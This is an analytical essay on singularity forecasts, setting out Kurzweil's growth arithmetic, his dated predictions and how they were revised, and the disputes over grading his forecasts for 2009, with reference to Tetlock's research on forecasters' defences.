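# How singularity proponents and critics respond to challenges to their forecasts

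## What singularity forecasts claim and what counts as revising one

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too deep to foresee. That intelligence might belong to machines or to people who have enhanced their minds with machines. Proponents argue that such a point, or the AI-driven acceleration leading up to it, is likely within decades or sooner. Critics dispute the date, the mechanism, or whether the forecast means anything. Both sides have made checkable predictions. How they respond when a prediction looks wrong gives some indication of how far to trust their next one.

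Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a memorial article, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled von Neumann saying that accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The founding text is therefore a secondhand account, and Ulam admitted in a December 1957 letter to Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste. Fisher and Severini also identify an earlier forecast that gave a date. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, wrote that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a year that has now passed.

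Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published the idea of the singularity in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the most ambitious case for the singularity, in books that place it in the mid-2040s.

### Three meanings of one word

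These people meant different things by "singularity." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of singularity thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. A stronger version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

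Human brains have produced all technological progress so far. Vinge's event horizon claim is that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. In the strong version of the claim, nobody can predict anything past that point, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would take a mind at least as smart.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published on it in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers build still smarter designers. In his strong claim, Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10 and the process dies out. If each triggers more than one,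 the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. Much of the debate about the intelligence explosion is over whether that number is above or below 1. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the loop into three parts, since AI may improve AI software, chip design, or chip production. Training a new model takes the least time and building a chip factory the most, so a forecast based on software alone can have a much shorter timeline than one that depends on new factories.

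Yudkowsky mainly complained that people mix the three together. The strong claims contradict one another, even though the core claims support one another. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, which would make progress much faster than the old trend.

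Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the singularity, but he separates two scenarios that share the name. In one, machines become superintelligent on their own and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves.

Singularity forecasts are hard to score because they involve different claims. A proponent whose dated prediction fails can still defend the core claim that change is speeding up, which the critic may never have denied. If a machine outperforms people on its own, that does not fulfil a forecast that human and machine minds will merge.

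### Exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of the curve that technological capability follows over time. Let *x* be a measure of technological capability, *x*₀ its starting value and *t* the time in years.

In exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage every year:

d*x*/d*t* = *r x*, which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ e^(*rt*)

In S-curve or logistic growth, a ceiling *K* gradually chokes the increase:

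d*x*/d*t* = *r x* (1 − *x*/*K*), which gives *x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *x*₀)/*x*₀) e^(−*rt*))

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises with capability:

d*x*/d*t* = *k x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *k x*₀ *t*)

Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, namely *t* = 1/(*k x*₀), where the bottom of the fraction becomes zero. Start all three at 1, with *r* and *k* at 0.1 and a ceiling of 100 for the S-curve, so that each begins by growing at about 10% a year:

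| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 40 | 54.6 | 35.5 | – |
| 60 | 403 | 80.3 | – |

The hyperbola doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25, and its infinitely many doublings all fit within ten years. The exponential doubles every 6.9 years.

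Exponential growth therefore has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Its percentage growth rate is the same in 2045 as in 1945. A forecaster who derives a date from an exponential trend must also choose a level of capability that counts as decisive, and critics can challenge that choice even where the trend is real. (Eden thinks the metaphor comes instead from black holes, where an outside observer cannot see past the horizon.) The exponential and the S-curve also stay close at first. After ten years they differ by less than 2%, and no real series of data on technology is clean enough to tell them apart at that stage.

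Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He claims in his law of accelerating returns that a new technology takes over as the last one levels off, so that progress across the whole series keeps growing exponentially. A critic who shows that one technology has reached its limit has not yet challenged that claim.

### What critics challenge

The mildest objection is that the singularity will happen, but later than forecast. Challenges to the mechanism are more serious, because if one succeeds, the forecaster has no grounds left for any date. In the economists' version, as Fisher and Severini present it, progress explodes only if innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up grow. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every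 13 years, which seems to count against an explosion. But doubling the number of researchers over the same period would offset that decline, and a proponent will reply that AI can supply them much faster, which Bloom's estimate can neither confirm nor rule out.

Proponents and critics sometimes disagree about what kind of challenge has been made. The physicist Theodore Modis has long argued that Kurzweil fits exponentials to processes that actually follow S-curves, which is a challenge to the mechanism. Kurzweil has replied that he and Modis differ only over when the curves will level off, which would make the dispute one about the date.

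Other critics doubt that anyone could test the forecast. Vinge invited this objection in 1983 when he wrote that the technical route to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important". If the route does not matter, the failure of any one approach does not count against his conclusion. The strong event horizon claim is also hard to test, because saying that the future will be unpredictable does not rule out any observation of it. The philosopher Margaret Boden would rather not argue about the far future at all, given the obstacles facing present AI.

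Other challenges concern motives. Critics have called the singularity a religion, a commercial pitch and a political ideology. The investor Marc Andreessen, himself an optimist, has said that some executives who warn about AI are "self-interested opportunists" who want regulation to shut out competitors. A motive is a fair reason to check someone's work more carefully, but it can't show that a date is wrong. Critics' motives can be questioned too, since they also have reputations to protect.

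Fisher and Severini think that most of this disagreement is not about the technology. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the outcome as inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely. Weak skeptics, typified by Modis, fit curves to history as the proponents do, but they fit different curves. Strong skeptics deny that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

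They argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, openly or by assumption: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. They say that none of the answers can be proved scientifically, and that knowing how AI systems work does not settle the questions. They are suspicious of surveys for the same reason. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and turned to polls of experts instead. But one of those polls had a response rate of 31%, and people who answer questions about the arrival of human-level AI tend to be those who already take the idea seriously, so the results may reflect the same assumptions as the earlier arguments.

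This seems right about arguments that run from the Big Bang to the 2040s. It is less convincing for a forecast that gives a milestone and a year in the near future, because such a forecast can fail whatever its author believes about history. Even the question about innovation is partly a matter of measurement, as their own use of Bloom's figures suggests.

Their classification does show who can revise what. Someone who gives a probability can lower it, while someone who considers the singularity inevitable can change the date but has no probability to lower. A skeptic who declines to forecast has made no prediction that could turn out wrong. A skeptic who forecasts by fitting curves, as Modis does, runs the same risk of being wrong as the proponents.

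### How a forecaster can answer

Suppose someone predicted in 2015, with 80% confidence, that robots would fold the laundry in most American homes by 2025. A critic points out that they don't.

Suppose a critic challenges a forecast that household robots will do the laundry. A revision is an openly stated change to a date, a probability or a mechanism, made because of evidence or criticism. The forecaster might move the date to 2040, for example, because robot hands improved more slowly than assumed. Correcting a detail means conceding the claim about laundry but standing by the rest of the chapter on household robots. Postponement means giving a new year without changing the reasoning. Reinterpretation means reading the original sentence in a way that makes it true or nearly true, for instance by counting a tumble dryer with a chip in it as a robot. The forecaster may also dispute the critic's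 reading because the original said "could" and the critic quoted it as "would".

That last answer is sometimes correct, and the only way to check is to look up what the forecaster wrote. A forecaster can also give a later date without evading the challenge. Forecasters often give a median date, the date by which they put the chance of the event at 50%. Someone who thinks an event has a 6.7% chance of happening each year has a median ten years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still ten years away, so the date has moved by a year even though the forecaster hasn't changed any opinion. A shift needs explaining only if it is larger or smaller than the forecaster's own model implies.

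Bayes' rule provides a standard for how far to revise confidence in a theory. The odds on the theory after the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence was under the theory than under its rival. Suppose the laundry forecaster gave even odds to the theory and a rival view under which the robots had only a 20% chance of appearing. The robots' absence had a probability of 20% under the forecaster's theory and 80% under the rival, so the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and confidence in the theory should drop from 50% to 20%.

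The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied whether experts do this. He became interested in the question in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power in the Soviet Union. American liberals had expected Ronald Reagan to drive the Soviet Union into retrenchment, and conservatives had expected it never to change. Both were wrong, but Tetlock recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that practically everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, decided they had forced the Soviets to change.

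Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. In a 2007 public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he gave examples of what people say when a forecast fails, such as that it almost went their way, that it was the right mistake to make, or that they will be proved right later. He treats these defences systematically in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to a summary by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, the fourth chapter, "Honoring Reputational Bets", uses Bayes' rule as the benchmark and catalogues "belief system defenses", including being off on timing, the close call and bad luck. In an earlier book chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock followed experts as events confirmed or refuted their forecasts, and asked whether their defences were rational as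 well as whether they worked. Experts generally relied on theory and clung to their beliefs, and those who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions did so most. Tetlock calls these experts hedgehogs, after the Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one great thing, and he found that they forecast worse than the foxes.

Kurzweil, who applies one law to the whole history of the universe, is nearly a pure hedgehog, and Modis, with his S-curves, is close to one. Tetlock's results don't discredit either of them outright. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses his data, points out that his project dealt mainly with geopolitical questions that resolved within one, three or five years. Tetlock also grants that hedgehogs occasionally get the most far-fetched predictions right, though they get many wrong. And someone who forecasts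 an event for the 2040s can still say "I'll be proved right later" without making an excuse, because the date hasn't come. Until it does, critics can test only the nearer predictions that the same forecaster derived from the same theory.

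## How Kurzweil puts the case to the public

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text and speech recognition systems who now works at Google, has made the same public argument since the 1990s. He starts from the falling price of computing, estimates how much computing a human brain does, and works out when machines will be able to do as much. The argument appeals to people partly because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

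### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century could each carry out for $1,000, in constant dollars. He used a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the value, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His line curved upwards because computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate is also growing.

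Most people knew the trend as Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil's chart starts decades before the transistor and covers five technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Their S-curves, joined end to end, form one long exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

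His explanation is feedback, since better computers help engineers design the next ones. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, which gives *W* = *W*₀ e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

That is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds money. Success attracts investment, so spending on computing also grows exponentially, as *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), and knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing power. The solution has one exponential inside another, where *A* is a constant:

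*W* = *A* exp((*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*))

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil also considers hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. He rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

Kurzweil's result depends heavily on his first assumption, that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. He calls this conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. But if ideas get harder to use as they accumulate, and computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, then computing power grows linearly in the simple model. Adding the growing investment produces only an ordinary exponential. His data may support the stronger assumption for the twentieth century, but the model can't show that it will continue to hold.

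### From the curve to 2045

To forecast a date, Kurzweil first estimates how much computing power a machine needs to match the human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for one brain. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶ cps for a machine that does what all the brain's regions do, and 10¹⁹ cps for one that simulates every neuron in detail. At 10¹⁶ cps per person, the total for ten billion people is 10²⁶ cps.

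He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. If *S* is the cps that $1,000 buys, then

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03, so $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ cps, or one human brain. The same sum for other years gives:

| Year | cps for $1,000 | Human brains, at 10¹⁶ cps each |
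|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | far less than one |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 120 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 240 million |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 14 billion |

Kurzweil made the argument for 2045 in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000. In the early 2030s each purchase would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps), so a year's new computers would add up to 10²⁶ cps, as much as all living human brains. Kurzweil doesn't count that as the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, which would make a year's new computers a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

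These numbers don't fit together well. His own formula reaches 10²⁶ cps only in 2049, the year he gives in the appendix, and in 2045 it falls short by a factor of about 40. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2031 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would take thirty doublings in fourteen years, or one every five or six months. Yet in a set of questions and answers from the same year, Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gave a doubling time of about a year, at which a billionfold increase takes thirty years. (He did add that specialised chips and shared computing over the internet might raise the early-2030s number to 10²⁰. Even from there, he would need a doubling every eight months or so.)

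The choice of a billion is also hard to justify. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found it unclear why matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. A billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should already have happened.

Kurzweil has a good answer to people who dispute his estimate of the brain's computing power. On his curve, needing ten times as much computing delays the forecast by only about three years, and even the estimate of 10¹⁹ moves the date for matching one brain from 2023 to about 2032. The forecast is much more sensitive to the growth rate. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule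 for the Singularity". But his old formula implies a roughly 220,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times what he reports.

Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which agrees with the 11,200 figure. Other numbers in the 2024 book imply that the doubling time averaged about twenty months between 1959 and 2005, so progress sped up somewhat. Growth remained exponential and far outpaced a straight line, but it didn't accelerate the way the double exponential requires. At sixteen months per doubling, a billionfold increase takes forty years.

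Kurzweil has always accepted that hardware alone would not be enough. In Edge's *The Singularity* he describes the hardware forecast as generally accepted and the software as the controversial part. In 2005 he proposed developing the software by copying the brain's methods. Scanners were doubling in resolution every year, and he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

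### What stayed fixed and what moved

Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges chatting with it by text could not tell it from a person. He repeated the date in 2005 and 2024, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The 2045 date has also survived from the 2005 book to the 2024 one. The forecasts around those two dates have changed more:

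| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Scale of the change by then | one year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence | human minds expand "many millions-fold" |
| Computing per dollar doubles | about every year | about every 16 months |
| Nanotechnology matures | 2020s | 2030s |
| Biotechnology's big advance against disease | 2010s | the decade after 2024 |

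Kurzweil moved his forecast for nanotechnology back by about a decade but kept 2045 as his date for the singularity. This postponement matters most because he relies on nanotechnology to connect brains to computers.

Kurzweil's definition of "singularity" changed too. In the questions and answers of 2005, he describes tiny robots inside the brain and an "intimate merger" of people with their technology. He calls this "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancements can't follow. In 2024, he writes that people will merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their biology, and he calls this event the singularity. If by 2045 machines were improving themselves faster than anyone could follow, but nobody had connected a brain to one, only the 2005 forecast would have come true.

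Kurzweil has consistently said that the singularity is not literally infinite. In the *Epilogue* to his 2005 book, he wrote that it would not bring infinite computation or memory, and in 2024 he called the term a metaphor for a change that people can't yet comprehend.

Kurzweil's account of the route to human-level AI has also changed. In 2001 he called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software, though he also expected engineers to train neural networks, which learn from examples, to read the world's literature. In 2024 he credits the recent breakthroughs to large neural networks, which he says are only roughly modelled on brains. His general claim holds up well here, since researchers had the basic idea of neural networks in the 1960s and it became practical once computing was cheap enough. His more specific expectation that brain scanning would supply the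 design looks much weaker.

Meanwhile, other forecasters moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI around 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus fell from the 2040s and 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later to as early as 2026, which he says puts him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". This shift is good evidence for Kurzweil, who held to 2029 when most of the field thought it absurd. It is weaker evidence for how he derived the date, because he attributes the shift to surprising progress in AI, and someone who had never seen his chart could have reacted to that progress in the same way.

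### Books, charts and a stock talk

Kurzweil's books reached readers far beyond computer science. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a magazine profile, credits his 1999 bestseller with reviving the debate over machine intelligence and describes him as announcing the next new thing "through a megaphone". His 2005 book has more than forty graphs. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists logarithmic plots of memory per dollar, processor speed, genetic data, internet hosts and nanotechnology citations. Kurzweil's 2001 essay plots the number of internet hosts on both an ordinary and a logarithmic axis. On the ordinary axis, the internet seems to come from nowhere in the mid-1990s, but the logarithmic axis shows that it had been growing for years.

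He also tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The amounts seem small for the first half of the board, then become ruinous. In 2001 Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computing performance since the Second World War, which put the world at the start of the second half. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no such part, because where it seems to turn upwards depends on how the axes are drawn. On any chart that ends today, the most recent years look steepest.

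Kurzweil's most quoted figure is his forecast that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The total comes to about 20,000 if the rate doubles every decade and the rate at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. If the rate rose continuously instead, the total would be about 14,800.

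Kurzweil says others disagree because they hold an "intuitive linear" view. Any short stretch of an exponential looks straight, he argues, so even experts project the current pace forward. His example is the human genome project, whose critics calculated from early scanning speeds that it would take thousands of years. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. This is a fair answer to someone who has ignored compounding, but it doesn't answer a critic like Modis, who accepts that the curves start out exponential and disputes what happens next.

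When people object that futurists are often wrong, Kurzweil points to his own record. In 2005 he said he had been making accurate predictions for over twenty years, and he has since claimed 86% accuracy. Reviewers have also accepted this kind of evidence. *'Human' machines*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book, advised readers to take him very seriously because of his "proven track record".

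Kurzweil changes his presentation very little. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), the interviewer asked how he would explain his vision to an intelligent twelve-year-old, and he replied that he would explain it the same way to anyone. That October he gave a talk called "The Ubiquity and Predictability of the Exponential Growth of Information Technology" at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. According to The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Summit* (2011), he gave a talk with the same title two years later, with new and updated graphs.

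The Summits gave Kurzweil a sympathetic audience. More than 800 people came to the fourth one, in New York, and Myers (2009) reports in *Machine Intelligence* that a weekend ticket cost $498. But the programme went beyond Kurzweil's theory, and included the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and a talk comparing methods of forecasting technology.

Kurzweil (2009) presented another venture, Singularity University, in his February TED talk *A university for the coming singularity*. He founded it with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports fees of $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for ten weeks of graduate study, and observes that such enterprises depend on the credibility of his vision. Diamandis, as Kurzweil's business partner, was not a disinterested reviewer when he later praised Kurzweil's "accurate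 projections" on the cover of the 2024 book, though these business ties don't make the projections wrong.

### The 2009 talk on his critics

At the 2009 Summit, Kurzweil also gave a talk called "Critics of the Singularity". A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal on technology and society, reported on it live. Kurzweil began with things computers could now do that critics had once said they never would. He then responded to the argument from incredulity, which rejects a claim only because it is hard to believe. He also said that people stop being impressed by an achievement once they understand how it works.

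Kurzweil next discussed computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. He objected that this would deprive people of great benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that the work would go underground. He said the best way to give future AIs good values was for people to have those values now. He then talked about the Luddites, who oppose technology. The blogger gives no details of what came after that.

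The blogger thought Kurzweil was picking "really low-hanging fruit", answering common misconceptions without engaging his smartest critics, and mostly repeating his book. The blogger was not a friendly witness, and complained that the audience had come "for the man, not for the ideas". But the judgement fits the details of the blogger's report, which doesn't mention whether the curves will level off or whether software can keep up with hardware.

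It would be unfair as a judgement of his work as a whole. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, which reprints part of the 2005 book, lists the objections he answers there, including the claims that exponential growth will flatten, that software will be a bottleneck and that the brain is too complex to understand. He had also answered other speakers at the same Summit. A separate post in The New Atlantis (2009) reports him arguing that human-level AI does not need quantum computing and that quantum effects play no part in how the brain works. So he had answers to harder objections, but the blogger's account of the talk about his critics includes none of them.

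Some listeners still had those objections afterwards. *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), a collection of press extracts edited by Andy Ross, includes a report by Stuart Fox of *Popular Science*. Fox admired the clarity of Kurzweil's case but expected neuroscience to reveal ever more complexity, which would keep raising the computing power needed and pushing back the date. Kurzweil could have replied that each tenfold increase would delay the date by only a few years. That would not have answered Fox's other doubt, whether anyone knew what would happen once a machine had the computing power of a brain.

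### The forecast since 2024

Writers still present 2029 and 2045 as Kurzweil's dates, but they don't always attach the same forecasts to them. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines, but that wording predates the 2024 book. An article by the news agency Mediafax, published after the book, cites an interview with *The Guardian* in which he expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and multiply intelligence a million times by 2045.

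## Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in great detail, usually in the present tense. After 2009 ended, he scored his chapter on that year at 94.4% and later at 86%. Volunteers who graded the same chapter scored it below 50%. The graders differed in how they interpreted his predictions and how they counted them.

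### The exchange with Anissimov and Rennie

The argument began before the end of 2009, when Daniel Lyons of *Newsweek* went through Kurzweil's older books and found many of the predictions "wildly, laughably wrong". Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* quotes Lyons's examples, which include an economic boom lasting through 2009, cars that drive themselves using sensors in the highway, and widespread speech recognition. Kurzweil said he "was off by a few years" on the cars and speech recognition. He then sent *Newsweek* a letter complaining that its sidebar listed only three of his accurate predictions and a larger number of "false" ones, several of which he considered true.

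In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 were wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Another 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off, and 1 was wrong, though he said he had meant it as a joke.

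Kurzweil was right that a list of failures can't establish a failure rate. Even if all seven predictions Anissimov listed were wrong, Kurzweil could have got the other 101 right and scored 93.5%. But the list can still be used to test Kurzweil's grading. If he marked a false prediction as correct even when someone had specifically questioned it, his marks for the others need checking too.

Kurzweil had promised Anissimov a full analysis. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) gives the original wording of each prediction, his grade and his defence of the grade. The total number of predictions had grown to 147, of which he marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

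The report is dated October 2010, but John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, had not seen it when he wrote his critique for IEEE Spectrum late that year. He worked from Kurzweil's reply to Anissimov instead. Rennie thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal, and most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

Kurzweil objected, first attacking the word "foolproof", which he emphasized heavily. Rennie had never used the word; an editor added it to one of his sentences after he had reviewed the edited text. The magazine published a correction on 30 December 2010. Kurzweil had reason to complain about the word as printed, but the correction doesn't affect any of Rennie's examples.

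The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp, writing for *Forbes*, also reviewed the chapter and found most of its predictions for 2009 wrong.

### How the count affects the score

Kurzweil's percentages depend on which of his categories count as successes:

| Counted as a success | First count (108) | Second count (147) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Entirely or essentially correct | 102 (94.4%) | 127 (86%) |
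| At least partially correct | 105 (97%) | 144 (98%) |

Kurzweil uses the measure in the middle row, and his second count was lower on it than his first. To his credit, he published it anyway. Most of the drop comes from the "partially correct" category, which grew from 3 predictions to 17. The second count also dropped the category for predictions that were off by about ten years.

The total of 147 depends on how one counts the chapter's predictions. Kurzweil has given totals of 108 and 147. Armstrong, whose assessments come later in this section, first counted 63 paragraphs of predictions and later divided the chapter into 172 statements.

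Kurzweil often divides a sentence and grades each part. He predicted that a person's computer would routinely translate phone calls, and he counts the statement that it "also serves as her phone" as a separate, correct prediction. He marks "virtually all communication is digital and encrypted" as partially correct, but marks the end of the same sentence, about governments having the keys, as correct. Some of his successes are predictions that something would not happen. He predicted that games would surround players with sights and sounds but that a satisfactory tactile environment would not yet exist, and he marks both halves correct.

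Kurzweil grades several of his weaker predictions without dividing them into separate claims. For example, he wrote that people would create most text by dictating to computers, that they would still use keyboards, and that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He concedes that most text is not dictated, but counts the whole passage as one partially correct prediction. If he had divided it, the main claim would have counted as wrong. He does not always divide his successful predictions, however, and counts three sentences about eyeglass displays as a single correct prediction.

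Splitting some ideas into more statements than others can change a score a great deal. Suppose a forecaster spells out each of ten ideas in four statements and gets eight of the ideas right. The score is 80% if each idea counts once, but 94% (32 out of 34) if each correct idea counts as four statements and each wrong idea as one.

### Four predictions word by word

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" and a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. He defended this to Anissimov by writing that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today are in fact 3D chips". Rennie answered that 3D chips were a niche product, found in some memory chips, image sensors and a few other devices. He cited a 2008 market survey by the research firm Yole Développement, which projected that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market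 and 6% of the rest.

In his report, Kurzweil makes the narrower claim that most image sensors and most MEMS (microscopic mechanical devices such as motion sensors) are 3-D chips. He also cites a forecast that chips with one newer kind of vertical wiring will reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. He still marks his prediction correct. The part about a transition holds up well, and Rennie agreed that 3-D chips would soon become widespread. But "commonly used" was at best a few years early, so the prediction belonged in Kurzweil's own "essentially correct" category. Kurzweil also dropped his claim about "many if not most semiconductors" without admitting that it was wrong.

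Kurzweil has a better case on eyeglass displays. He wrote that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", with a tiny laser projecting images onto the retina. Rennie objected that Kurzweil was defending this prediction by pointing out that a few such systems existed, but Kurzweil had claimed little more than that. He could name products from Microvision, Brother and NEC, and US Army units that had used such displays for years. Critics who mark the prediction false are probably reading "used" as "widely used".

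However, Kurzweil sometimes made a much bolder version of the same prediction. Rennie quotes him telling the TED conference in February 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear" and that images would be written directly to people's retinas. His count of 147 covers only the 1999 book, so he counts the cautious version as correct and leaves out the bolder one.

Rennie used the TED talk to make a good argument against loose readings of predictions. If "computers will disappear" means only that phones and other small devices will take over many of their functions, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it, because smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale in 2005. A forecaster deserves no credit for a prediction under any interpretation that would have made it true on the day of the forecast.

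The book says that phone translation technology "is commonly used for many language pairs". Kurzweil points to apps that came out in 2009, including Sakhr's for Arabic and Jibbigo's for Spanish and English. He accepts that people could argue about how "common" they were, but adds that he never said "ubiquitous". Rennie thought this defence relied too much on the exact wording. Yet Kurzweil also skips part of that wording, since he never explains how his examples amount to "many" language pairs. The 2009 phone apps he cites cover two, and Jibbigo added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic only in 2010.

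He also grades this technology twice. In the chapter on communication, he rates his prediction of phone translation "essentially correct". Under disabilities, he had predicted that listening machines for deaf people would translate speech in real time and that hearing people would commonly use them too. He says this "refers to a 'translating telephone'", cites Jibbigo again, and marks it correct.

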